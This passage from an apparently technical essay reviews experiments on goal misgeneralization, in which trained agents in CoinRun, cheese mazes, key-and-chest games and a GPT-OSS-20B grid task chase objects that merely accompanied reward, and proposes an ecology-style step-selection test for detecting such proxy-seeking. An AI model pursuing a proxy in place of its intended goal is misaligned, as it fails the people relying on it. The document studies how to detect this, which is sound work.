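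False beliefs can also make an agent look less goal-directed than it is. Arghal and colleagues had a language model navigate grids and used its internal activations to reconstruct where it seemed to think things were. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were at most about 75% accurate, so this figure is rough, but it suggests that many of the errors came from false beliefs about the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal.

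### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that a goal-directedness score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their arguments are about special cases. If a maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is behaving optimally. This is a weak objection to MEG, which is zero in that case, as they acknowledge. MacDermott and colleagues treat MEG as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants it. In another case, two mice compete for the same cheese, so each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculation quickly becomes intractable, which is a limitation, though not for a maze with one agent.

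Their point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or any food, and it might want it now or later. An agent in the lamp maze might likewise seek lamps, bright cells or yellow objects. If the lamp is the only bright or yellow thing in every maze, all three goals get the same score, and the analyst decides which to test.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more broadly that whether a system counts as an agent depends on prior choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its surroundings, and that these choices are arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this turns agency into a property of the observer's perspective.

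The best reply is to accept that the score is relative. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the measure "makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives". Once the analyst states the goal, the possible actions, the baseline and the mazes, the score is a fact about the agent's behaviour, and anyone who repeats the calculation gets the same number. The agent at the junction scores 0.14 against random moves and zero against its own habits. Both figures are correct, but it would be a mistake to report the first as though it were the second. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using such scores as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the scores only in suitable settings.

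*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves limits on what can be inferred from behaviour, so a score from one set of mazes may still be a poor guide to others.

The objection applies less to attraction than to goal-directedness, because the designer can measure attraction without attributing a goal to the agent. But to find out whether the agent responds to lamps or to anything bright, the designer would need mazes with unlit lamps and with bright objects that aren't lamps.

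## What have experiments found about trained agents and objects that only accompanied the reward?

Researchers have tested trained agents with coins, cheese, keys, dishes and coloured shapes, usually by moving an object from its training position. Most did not report how often an agent would have reached the object by chance, but we can sometimes work this out from the experiment's design.

### Moving the coin and the cheese

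In CoinRun, a side-scrolling video game, the agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they put the coin at a random reachable spot, the agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Even agents that had only seen coins at the end of the level still missed the coin less often than the team calculated for an invisible coin, so the coin may have attracted them slightly. The evidence is inconclusive because the team counted a miss only when an agent reached the end of the level, and deaths on the way could also have lowered the number of misses.

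An agent that runs to the end might be heading for the wall there, or it might just tend to run right. To find out, the team let agents pass through the end wall. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it kept going, so the true chance of stopping there is unlikely to be above 3%. The best-known example of goal misgeneralization may therefore involve very little attraction to any object or place. A movement kernel in which most steps go right would predict much of the agent's track.

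The training method also trains a critic, a second output of the network that estimates the value of each state. The critic's estimate was highest just to the left of the wall, and in 950 images from different stages of the levels, the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to the estimate. A designer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have concluded that the goal was to be beside the wall, but the agent ran straight through it.

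The same team trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, in mazes where its reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they placed the cheese at random, the agent went to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, enlarging the region each time. The agents kept using the corner as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

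These mazes have exactly one route between any two cells, so it is easy to estimate how often an agent would reach the cheese by accident. Suppose the route to the corner covers 40 of a maze's 200 open cells. An agent that walks straight to the corner will pick up randomly placed cheese in 20% of such mazes, even if it ignores the cheese.

### Predicting when the agent goes for the cheese

In a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Peli and Alex used regression to study when one of these maze agents would leave the route to the top-right corner. During training, the cheese, which was the reward, had always been in the 5-by-5 block of squares in that corner, so the corner was a proxy for the reward.

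Runs were recorded in 10,000 different mazes, but only 5,239 of the mazes had a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. In the others, typically because the cheese was on the way to the corner, an agent heading only for the corner would have picked up the cheese anyway. Including those mazes would have greatly exaggerated the agent's attraction to cheese.

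In the 5,239 mazes, always guessing the more common outcome would be right 71.4% of the time. Peli and Alex tried 11 features, nearly all of them distances, as predictors of whether the agent got the cheese. Six distances beat 71.4% on their own, and each had a negative coefficient, meaning that the agent got the cheese more often when the distance was short. With all six in one regression, some of the signs changed:

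| Distance | Accuracy on its own | Coefficient with all six |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 77.3% | −2.52 |
| Cheese to corner square, in steps | 73.2% | +1.14 |
| Cheese to corner block, straight line | 77.5% | +0.28 |
| Cheese to corner block, in steps | 73.5% | −0.003 |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −1.20 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.52 |

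The coefficient in the second row may be positive because the first four distances measure nearly the same thing, so the regression can give one of them too large a negative coefficient and correct for it with a positive coefficient on another. This is more likely than the literal reading, that the agent prefers cheese that is a long walk from the corner.

Peli and Alex kept the three distances whose coefficients stayed clearly negative, and those three alone predicted 82.4% of outcomes. The effects of two of them were still hard to separate, because the walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese had a correlation of 0.886. A correlation of r between two features multiplies the variance of their coefficients by 1/(1 − r²), or 4.65 here, so the standard errors were a little over twice what they would have been for uncorrelated distances. Dropping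 either distance lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance didn't lower accuracy at all, so Peli and Alex regard its effect as only weakly supported.

Comparing predictions with the 71.4% baseline shows whether the distances help predict the outcome, not whether cheese attracts the agent. An agent that headed for the corner and sometimes took a wrong turn would also reach the cheese more often when the cheese was close. Testing for attraction would require a baseline from the same mazes without the cheese.

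Peli and Alex also edited some mazes by hand, which gives better evidence. They moved walls to lengthen the walk from the decision square to the cheese while keeping every straight-line distance the same. The agent reliably became less likely to set off towards the cheese. They looked at the agent's first move because an erratic agent has more chances to go wrong on a longer walk, and so would reach distant cheese less often even if it were just as strongly drawn to it. They describe these checks as extensive but not rigorous. Making the same edits in mazes without cheese would show whether the new walls alone had changed the agent's first move.

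The straight-line distances also matter for inverse reinforcement learning. If an agent gets a fixed reward for the cheese and another for the corner, and discounts both over time, its choices should depend on the number of steps and not on distance through walls. But this agent seemed more attracted to cheese that was closer to the corner in a straight line. Peli and Alex suspect that several learned rules compete for control of the agent, each stronger in situations that resemble training. They acknowledge that a more complex reward function might also fit, such as one that gives the agent a small reward on every turn for being near the corner.

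### Food patches in a simulated wilderness

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied trained agents much as ecologists study animals. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares with herds of cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agent sees only the 9-by-11 window around it. Its reward depends on keeping health, food, water and energy above half their maximum. Eating is not rewarded directly, so a herd is a means of staying well fed.

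After exploring a new arena, the agents went back to food patches they had already found. The team fitted a regression to predict which patch an agent would return to, given each patch's history. The agents favoured patches where they had eaten less often and avoided patches where they had met more predators, but being close to water made no difference.

This is a used-available design in which the available places are the patches an agent already knows. The team dated each choice to 50 steps before the agent ate, so a patch more than 50 steps away at that moment can never be the chosen one. If predators were more common in remote patches, an agent that ignored predators would seem to avoid predators unless the model accounted for distance.

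Counting only the trips that end in a meal can also create an apparent preference. Cows disappear as the agent eats them, and new ones take time to spread. An agent that visited patches at random would eat more often where it had eaten less before, because more food was left there. Recording where the agent goes, whether or not it eats there, would remove this effect.

In ForageWorld, it also matters whether a designer counts time or arrivals. The agents spent about 26% of their steps asleep, typically in corners where predators were less likely to reach them. A selection ratio based on time would give those corners a high score, reflecting where the agents sleep rather than what they travel to find.

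### Keys that open nothing

Keys make good test objects because they are useful only if there is something to open. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

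An agent wandering through the test mazes would also collect keys more often than it opened chests, because keys were twice as common. The detours are therefore better evidence than the totals. Even better evidence is that the agent occasionally spent the rest of a run trying to reach the collected keys, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Neither chance encounters nor usefulness can explain this, because the displayed keys are unreachable and useless.

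Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar game with ten keys and three chests, and measured the average number of keys the agent carried. They suggest that carrying more than three is a sign of collecting too many. But the agent picks up a key automatically whenever it steps on one, so an agent looking only for chests would still collect some spare keys.

Arghal and colleagues tested how GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, responds to a useless key. The model saw a small grid as text and chose one move at a time. It was told to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The researchers did about 100 runs with a locked door that needed the key, about 100 with the door removed, and about 100 pairs of runs in a grid with two equally short routes. In each pair, one run had a key on one of the routes and the other used the same grid without the key.

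| Grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal | Moves that were optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and locked door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key, no door | 17.0% | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Two equal routes, key on one | 67.3% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Two equal routes, no key | – | 75.5% | 74.3% |

In the grids without a door, 75% of the non-optimal moves went towards the key, and the team concludes that the key distracted the model. Whether 75% is high depends on what share would go towards the key by chance, which varies with the layout. Suppose the goal is below and to the right of the agent in an open grid, so that the non-optimal moves are up and left. If the key is at the upper left, both moves lead towards it, and the share will be 100% even for a model that ignores keys. If the key is at the upper right, only the upward move leads towards it, and the share for such a model might be 50%. If the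 key is at the lower right, neither move does, and the share will be zero.

The 75% also comes from few moves. With at most 30 moves per run and 97.2% of moves optimal on average, 100 runs could have contained at most 84 wasted moves. The wasted moves were not independent, because a five-step detour to the key counts as five wasted moves towards it.

In the two-route grids, the chance rate of picking up the key depends on how often runs stray into both routes. If every run took only one route, chosen at random, the chance rate would be 50%. With about 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the observed 67.3% would be more than three standard errors above chance. But the model made many mistakes in these grids, and a run that enters both routes can pick up the key by accident. If that happened in 20% of runs and the rest split evenly, the chance rate would be 20 + 40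 = 60%, and the observed rate would be only about one and a half standard errors above it.

The model might also pick up more keys out of a habit of choosing "right" over "down" when both are equally good, if the key were usually on the right-hand route. Arghal and colleagues reflected and rotated their ordinary grids and found no significant change in performance. This doesn't rule out such a habit, because their accuracy score counts either of two equally good moves as correct.

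The runs without a key could settle both problems. The share of them that crossed the square where the key would have been is p₀, the rate of incidental visits, and subtracting it from 67.3% would give the attraction. The team doesn't report this share. They do report that paths with and without the key overlapped by about 66% on average, and they take this as a sign that the key changed the model's behaviour. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs in the same keyless grid would also differ. Measuring the overlap between pairs of keyless runs would show how much of the difference is due to the key.

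Even if the model were clearly attracted to keys, the cause would be uncertain. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text that keys go with progress in games. But the prompt also contained a long explanation of how keys open doors, with emphasis on the need to pick up the key first. A model that followed this advice too literally would behave the same way. Removing the explanation from the prompt, or calling the object a stone, would help separate the two possible causes.

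### Two objects in the same maze

A designer can avoid measuring availability or estimating a chance rate by placing two objects at random in the maze and recording which one the agent reaches first. Any maze is then as likely as the same maze with the two objects swapped, so an agent that doesn't distinguish between them will reach each one first equally often, however it moves.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 runs, so it followed colour rather than shape.

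That figure is biased toward the gem because it leaves out the runs in which the red line blocked the way to the gem but keeps those in which the gem blocked the way to the line. Suppose each kind makes up 20% of mazes. With the first kind left out, an indifferent agent would reach the gem first in all of the second kind and in half of the other 60%, which is 50 of every 80 mazes, or 62.5%. The observed 89% is still more than five standard errors above this, so the conclusion holds, but it would be better to leave out both kinds or neither.

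*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested agents with pairs of objects on a much larger scale. It trained 298 agents in 8-by-8 mazes to reach a particular object, such as a red cross. Some agents had a second stage of training with a different goal, and some had a distractor in the maze that never affected the reward. The test used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that no agent had been trained to seek. Each agent had 100 runs with each of the 276 possible pairs, for a total of about 8.2 million runs. Every run ended when the agent reached one of the objects or after 200 steps.

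Nothing in training told an agent how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so its choices could have been haphazard. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system from chess:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The formula is the same as for a selection coefficient, with 400 points equal to a β of ln 10, or 2.30. Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1 and B over C at 2 to 1 should choose A over C at 6 to 1. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

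The researchers fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.7% of those pairs, excluding near-ties where the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points.

The agents may have been even more consistent than that. With 100 runs, an agent with no preference within a pair will show a difference of at least 10 points by chance more than a third of the time. No score can predict the direction of such a difference more than half the time. If a tenth of the pairs in the test showed only chance differences, the scores would have been right for about 94% of the others.

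An agent that consistently chooses object A over object B might be seeking A or avoiding B, so its choices alone don't show attraction. Brown and Young also scored the outcome of reaching neither object and set that score to zero. A positive score for an object then means that the agent is more likely to reach it than to run out of time. This is a weak test of attraction because the mazes have only about 50 open squares, and an agent wandering for 200 steps would often run into an object.

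The pairs reveal more about what the agents had learned to look for. When the goal is a red cross, redness and the cross shape accompany the reward equally often. Agents trained on red crosses later preferred crosses to red objects, while agents trained on red diamonds preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds. Overall, shape mattered more than colour, unlike in Langosco and colleagues' maze. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to all the agents, the cross counted about twice as much as red and nearly six times as much as black. Black was also the colour of the walls, which may be why agents learned little from it. Similarly, a designer can't assume whether a network trained with lamps will learn to seek their brightness, their shape or both.

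The order of training also mattered. Agents often still preferred features of their first goal after training on a second one. When the two goals shared a feature, agents learned less about the second goal's new features. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking, in which a familiar signal of food prevents an animal from learning about a new one. These results suggest that an agent that has already learned to find exits might learn less about lamps later placed beside them, although Brown and Young did not test that case directly.

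Using only the training history, their model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that considered only the last stage of training got 77.3%. They trained each agent from a single random starting point, so the results are better evidence of general patterns than of how much two agents with the same training would differ.

### Separating the proxy from the reward during training

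How strongly an agent is drawn to a proxy should depend on how often training separates the proxy from the reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied that frequency in three grid games. In one, a mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese, which usually lay on a dish. In another, the cheese was usually in the top left corner. In the test mazes, the cheese and the dish were placed at random, independently of each other.

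With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go for the cheese if the cheese was off the dish in about 1% of the training mazes. In the corner game, the cheese had to be away from the corner in about 10% of them. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. These thresholds suggest that an agent trained in the lamp maze, where the lamp is away from the exit in 2% of mazes, could learn to go for either the lamp or the exit.

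To confirm that the failing agents were pursuing the proxy, the team measured proxy return, the return an agent would have earned if the proxy had been the reward. In the dish game, the mouse's proxy return goes up by 1 point when it collects the dish. The team calculated proxy return over 512 steps in each of 256 test mazes and never used it in training. Agents that did badly at finding cheese generally had a high proxy return, so they could still get around the mazes.

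Proxy return counts every visit to the dish, including accidental ones, and the team did not compare it with a wandering agent's. But the dish game has a built-in control because the team placed the cheese and the dish by the same random rule, so an agent that ignored both would collect them equally often. The true return, which comes from cheese, therefore shows how often an agent might reach the dish by chance, and a high proxy return with a low true return is good evidence that the agent prefers dishes to cheese. The corner game has no such control, because a corner can't be moved and may be harder to reach than other squares.

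Using an agent trained with the cheese and dish always placed independently as the baseline would exaggerate how much pairing them in training drew other agents toward dishes. Reaching the dish ended the run, so the independently trained agent had an incentive to learn to avoid dishes. The team also repeated the dish six times in the agent's input to produce a clearer effect, so the experiment shows that a dish can become a proxy, but not how readily this would happen with an ordinary image.

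They propose a remedy based on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent actually gets. An adversary program chooses the training mazes with the highest regret. If the mouse follows the dish, its regret is high wherever the dish and cheese are apart, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until following the dish is no longer a good way to get reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return will be within ε of the best possible on any later mix of the mazes available to the adversary.

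Real training falls short of this ideal. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of mazes, and some worked when it was away even less often. When the cheese was in the corner of every training maze, most methods had no other kind of maze to select, but one version could move the cheese itself and succeeded even then. In the game with keys and chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it estimated the best possible return poorly.

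### What moving, removing and pairing add

Moving a lamp from one spot to another removes it from the first and adds it to the second, so the designer gets two comparisons from one change. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs in the same maze under each of three conditions, with these invented results:

| Lamp | Runs that visit spot X | Runs that visit spot Y |
|---|---|---|
| At X | 60 | 10 |
| At Y | 12 | 52 |
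| Removed | 15 | 12 |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that the lamp adds 48 visits at X and 42 at Y. Comparing each of those rows with the last row gives 45 and 40. Moving the lamp exaggerates its effect a little, because a lamp at Y draws the agent away from X. Removing the lamp avoids this problem but leaves the agent in an unfamiliar kind of maze. If the two estimates are close, as they are here, neither problem matters much.

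One set of runs without the lamp gives p₀ for every spot in the maze. The designer can then put the lamp in each spot in turn and map where it attracts the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did something similar with cheese. They tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and mapped the average return for each position. Some agents regularly failed to get the cheese in certain positions, which an average over random positions would have hidden. But without runs in the same maze with no cheese, such a map can't show whether an agent sought the cheese or came across it on its way to the corner.

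Pairing the lamp with another object, such as a dull block or a bright object of a different shape, tests which features of the lamp matter to the agent. The result is always relative to the other object, so finding out whether the agent is drawn to lamps at all still requires runs with the lamp removed.

These changes show whether an object affects where the agent goes, but not whether the agent is drawn to the object itself or only to what it leads to. Testing that requires leaving the object in place and removing its use, as Arghal and colleagues did when they took away the door. Key pickups fell from 100% to 17%, so most of them had depended on the door. The remaining 17% may reflect attraction to the key itself, confusion caused by the prompt, or runs that would have crossed that square without a key.

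## How should the test be run on a trained agent?

Nobody seems to have fitted a step-selection function (SSF) to a trained agent to test whether it seeks a proxy, though some studies have come close. *Development of swarm behavior in artificial learning agents* (2020) fitted several kinds of random walk to the tracks of learning agents, and *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned* (2023) compared trained foragers with Lévy walks. Both studies concern how agents move rather than what draws them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used an ecological software package to sort their agents' movements into three modes, and they used a regression to predict which food patch an agent would revisit. But the regression compared whole patches rather than single moves, and it had no movement kernel.

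The procedure here is therefore a proposal. Its parts come from ecology and from experiments on agents, but nobody has tried them together.

### Setting up the runs

The designer first writes down the suspected proxy, its rivals, and the features, time scale and cutoff to be used. If the suspected proxy is the lamp, its rivals include the exit, wide rooms, bright objects in general, dead ends and a habit of turning right. If a designer tests 20 features at a cutoff of 0.05 on an agent that ignores them all, on average one will still seem to matter. An ecologist with one season's data has to accept this risk, but the designer can explore in one set of mazes and run the test in another.

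In each maze, the designer draws a cell for the lamp and a cell for the exit independently, because the training mazes hardly ever separate the two. The network, with its weights frozen, then runs in four versions of the maze:

| Version | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Exit, no lamp | The movement kernel, and incidental visits to the lamp's cell |
| Exit and lamp | The lamp's selection coefficient, β |
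| Exit and a dull block in the lamp's cell | The effect of having any object there |
| Exit and lamp, with the agent starting beside the lamp | What the agent does after it arrives |

The agent looks for the exit even when there is no lamp, so the kernel needs a separate term for moves towards the exit. The designer can fit the first two versions together, with the same habits and exit term in both. The regression has the usual terms for left, right and back, plus terms for moves closer to the exit and closer to the lamp. Fitting the versions together includes the uncertainty about the agent's habits in the standard error of β.

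### Reading the policy directly

The designer can usually read the probability that the network gave to every move, whereas an ecologist sees only the move that an animal made. For the agent whose chance of a left turn rises from 20% to 40% when the lamp is on the left, the designer could read both probabilities from the network and calculate a β of 0.98 at that junction with no sampling error. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between junctions, mazes and networks.

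These probabilities also determine habits that last several moves. In *Optimal foraging strategies can be learned*, the agent decides after each small step whether to turn, so its policy determines the distribution of its run lengths. If it goes straight with probability 0.9 after each step, the chance that a run lasts exactly five steps is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 6.6%.

If an agent always takes its top-rated action, the fitted coefficients can grow without limit, and reading the policy helps. The agent's network usually still computes a score for every action, so the designer can measure how much the lamp raises the score for a left turn. A higher score alone doesn't count as attraction, though, because it doesn't change the agent's visits unless it changes which action ranks first.

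The designer can also stop a run at a junction, copy the agent and its maze, delete the lamp from one copy and let both continue. If the agent has a memory, it may still remember the lamp in the copy without it. To learn what the agent would have done had the lamp never been there, the designer has to restart the run from the beginning without the lamp.

### Choosing the time scale

Holloway (2019), in *Aggregating the conceptualisation of movement data*, tested habitat selection methods on simulated animals that followed known rules. When the analysis compared single steps, changing the interval between records could reverse the estimated response to the environment. Only comparisons of longer stretches of track recovered the expected response to linear features, such as roads, as their resistance to movement increased.

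Signer and colleagues, in the study that included Berlin's wild boar, found that the layout of the landscape mattered much more than the interval. Coefficients from their simulated animals were stable at every interval when habitats were finely mixed, but those from short intervals varied widely and sometimes had the wrong sign when habitats lay in large blocks. An animal inside a large block has the same habitat on every side, so its next step shows little about its preferences.

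The same would happen if the designer used "this cell is lit" as the feature. In the middle of a lit room every move leads to a lit cell, and far from the lamp none does. Using "closer to the lamp" as the feature avoids this problem. Ecologists whose tracking devices have a fixed battery life can get more contrast by recording less often, but the designer can add mazes instead.

Junctions are the natural unit of analysis for a maze agent. Suppose the agent turns towards the lamp and then walks ten cells down a corridor. All ten steps bring it closer to the lamp, but the agent made only one decision. If the kernel describes junctions, where the agent goes straight on half the time, the regression will count the ten steps as further evidence of attraction. To avoid this, the designer can leave corridor cells out or give them their own kernel. A second analysis could compare whole routes across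 several junctions, in case the agent plans beyond its next turn.

### When the agent changes its way of moving

An agent may explore until it sees the exit, then head straight for it. Pohle, Signer and colleagues (2024), in *How to account for behavioral states in step-selection analysis*, simulated animals that switched between two modes of behaviour, with 100 tracks of 1,000 steps in each scenario. They compared an ordinary SSF with two methods that account for the modes. One sorts steps into modes by speed and turning, then fits an SSF to each mode. The other, a hidden Markov SSF, estimates the modes and the preferences together.

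| Simulated animals | Error | Ordinary SSF | Sort first | Estimate together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference in either mode | Finds a preference | 16–17% | 4–6% | 2–6% |
| Attraction in the active mode only | Finds a preference in the inactive mode | – | 39–42% | 1–3% |
| Attraction in one mode, avoidance in the other | Finds no preference | 42–43% | 42–43% | 0% |

Sorting first did badly in the second row, although it put only about 6% of the steps in the wrong mode. The active animals had a strong preference, and the misplaced steps presumably made the inactive group appear to share some of it. In the third row, the animals moved the same way in both modes, so speed and turning couldn't separate the modes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues sorted their agents' movements by step size and turning but didn't estimate preferences within each mode, so this problem doesn't affect their results.

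When the simulated animals never switched modes, the joint model estimated one mode correctly but gave unusable figures for the other, so the analyst has to check how many modes there are. Bouderbala and colleagues propose naming up to three plausible modes in advance and using fewer if the fit fails certain checks. Each mode must account for at least 5% of the steps, and the chance of staying in a mode from one step to the next must be between 5% and 95%. An agent that explores for 100 steps at a stretch has about a 99% chance of continuing to explore at each step, so the upper limit would need to be higher for that agent.

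One of their modes is travelling towards a target, and they keep this mode only if the target's coefficient is significant. If a designer used the lamp as the target, the choice of model would depend on the same effect the designer wanted to test. The designer should therefore estimate that effect again in new mazes.

The results depended heavily on how the control steps were chosen. With 20 controls per step, the method found the right number of modes for only 16 to 52% of the animals that had two when the controls were scattered evenly, but for all of them when the controls were drawn to resemble real movement. A maze designer can avoid this problem by listing every possible move.

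Sometimes the designer can identify the agent's modes from the log instead of inferring them. For example, if the agent's behaviour changes when the exit comes into view, the designer can split the data at that moment and fit separate coefficients to each period.

### Memory of earlier visits

An agent that remembers where it has been may avoid those places or return to them. Kim and colleagues describe two features that ecologists add to an SSF to account for memory. An occurrence distribution maps how much an animal used each place during some earlier period, and time since last visit gives more weight to recent experience. Ecologists have to set aside the start of each track to calculate these features, and they never see what the animal did before it was collared. If the designer clears the agent's memory between runs, the log of each run covers everything the agent could remember during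 it.

Adding a term for familiarity can also hide attraction. If the lamp draws the agent to a cell five times, the cell becomes familiar because of the lamp, and the familiarity term may absorb some of the lamp's effect on the sixth visit. The designer can avoid this by analysing only the moves before the agent first reaches the lamp. The later moves are still worth analysing separately, because an agent that uses lamps as signs of an exit should lose interest after finding no exit there.

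### Flexible models

Researchers can use a neural network to look for effects they didn't think to include in a model. Forrest, Pagendam and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting animal movement with deepSSF*, trained one part of a network to represent a water buffalo's movement and another its choice of habitat. About 8,000 hourly steps from one animal were enough to train the network. It generally predicted the buffalo's next step better than ordinary SSFs did, including on data held back from training, but retraining it can give somewhat different predictions.

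Flexible models can also understate an effect that depends on circumstances. In a simulation with nine features, Fronville and colleagues found that their network had a lower average error than the usual regression (0.08 against 0.14), mainly because it rarely produced false interactions. Its error was higher for the three real interactions (0.27 against 0.15), because it shrank them towards zero. If lamps attracted an agent only after long corridors, such a network might underestimate the effect.

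A flexible model would therefore be most useful as a check on the simple SSF. If it predicts held-out moves much better, the SSF is missing an effect. The designer can look for that effect, add it as an ordinary term and test it in new mazes. There is less reason to fit a second network to imitate the trained agent when the agent itself is available.

### Mazes and networks as units

Choices in the same maze resemble one another. Suppose a log contains 1,000 choices, 20 from each of 50 mazes, and the correlation between choices within a maze is 0.2. A standard formula gives

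effective number = 1,000 ÷ (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2) = 1,000 ÷ 4.8 = 208

So the 1,000 choices are worth about 208 independent ones, and a standard error that ignores the correlation is too small by a factor of √4.8, or about 2.2. Collecting 100 choices from each maze instead of 20 would raise the effective number only to 240, and more data from the same 50 mazes could never raise it above 250. Taking 5 choices from each of 200 mazes would raise it to 556 while keeping the total at 1,000. The designer can get a realistic standard error for β by resampling whole mazes, refitting the model each time and measuring how much β varies.

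Placing the lamps at random also allows a test that doesn't require independent choices or even a correct kernel. The designer keeps the recorded tracks, redraws the lamp's cell in every maze by the original rule and recalculates β. If the agent ignores lamps, the real positions are equivalent to one more random draw, so with 999 redraws, β from the real positions should be among the 50 highest of the 1,000 values only 5% of the time. A positive result shows that the agent responds to the lamp somehow, possibly by bumping into it, so the runs with a dull block are still necessary.

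Mazes are the right unit only for questions about one network. To learn whether the training tends to produce lamp-seekers, the designer has to train several networks. Suppose β varies between networks with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the designer measures each network's β with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the average over ten networks is then 0.20. Running each network in four times as many mazes lowers this only to 0.19, while training ten more networks lowers it to 0.14.

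The average may also hide distinct types of network. In one of Fronville and colleagues' simulations, 20 animals belonged to four groups with different preferences, and their model placed members of the same group close together without being given the groups. Such a model could help if networks differ in many ways at once, but for lamps alone, a plot of each network's β would be enough.

### From single moves to whole tracks

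A clear coefficient at junctions doesn't guarantee many extra visits, so the designer also counts arrivals. Suppose the agent runs 100 mazes, each with and without the lamp, and reaches the lamp's cell in both versions of 12 mazes, only with the lamp in 48 and only without it in 3. It then arrives in 60 mazes with the lamp and 15 without it, a difference of 45 percentage points. Because both counts come from the same mazes, the designer can compare them maze by maze, which gives a standard error of about 5.5 points. The designer then compares the agent's count with those from random actions, the fitted walker and networks trained without the link between lamp and exit, to see what else could produce it.

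To test what the agent does after it reaches the lamp, the designer starts it beside the lamp with the exit visible some way off, then repeats the run with a dull block replacing the lamp. An agent drawn to exits should leave promptly in both cases. If it stays only beside the lamp, it is more likely to be drawn to the lamp itself. An agent placed there has no memory of walking to the lamp, so the designer should check that agents arriving on their own behave similarly.

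The fitted model should also reproduce the agent's tracks. In *Simulating animal space use from fitted integrated Step-Selection Functions (iSSF)*, Signer, Fieberg and colleagues (2024) fitted three models to data from an African buffalo called Cilla and simulated a track from each. The first included only distance to the river, and the simulated buffalo wandered out of the area where Cilla lived. The second added a home range, which kept the simulated buffalo in the area but let it cross the river, something Cilla never did in the data. The third treated the river as a barrier and produced a much more realistic track.

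A similar check could expose a fault in the lamp model. Suppose the real agent arrives at the lamp 0.8 times per run on average, while simulated agents with the fitted β arrive 2.1 times. The simulated agents may keep returning because the model gives the lamp the same pull after every visit, whereas the lamp may attract the real agent less after the first. A model can have this sort of fault even if it predicts single moves accurately. Forrest and colleagues' network predicted individual steps well, but its simulated buffalo wandered more widely than the real one because the network had no memory.

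### Calibrating the test

Before trusting a positive result, the designer should find out how often the whole procedure gives the wrong answer. Avgar and colleagues did this for step selection. They simulated 11,600 tracks from each fitted model, one from each cell of the map, and compared the simulated animals' use of space with the pattern that the true rules produced.

The designer can also check the test on the agent's own tracks from the runs without lamps. The designer picks a random cell in each maze, analyses the tracks as though a lamp had stood there, and repeats this with 1,000 sets of random cells. The true coefficient of these phantom lamps is zero, so about 50 of the 1,000 sets should give a significant result at a cutoff of 0.05. If 400 did, the kernel or the standard errors would be badly wrong.

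To check that the procedure can detect attraction, the designer can hide the lamp from the network and add a known pull toward it. At each junction, the program multiplies the network's probability for the lamp's branch by e, about 2.72, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The agent keeps its habits and memory but has a β of exactly 1, which the analysis should recover on average.

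Networks trained with a reward for lamps, or with lamps that never predicted the exit, provide a more realistic test. But the designer knows only how these networks were rewarded, not what they learned.

### What the agent can see

The test is harder when the agent sees only part of its world. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' agents saw only about 1% of theirs at a time. A regression that uses the full map may therefore test whether the agent responds to a lamp it has never seen.

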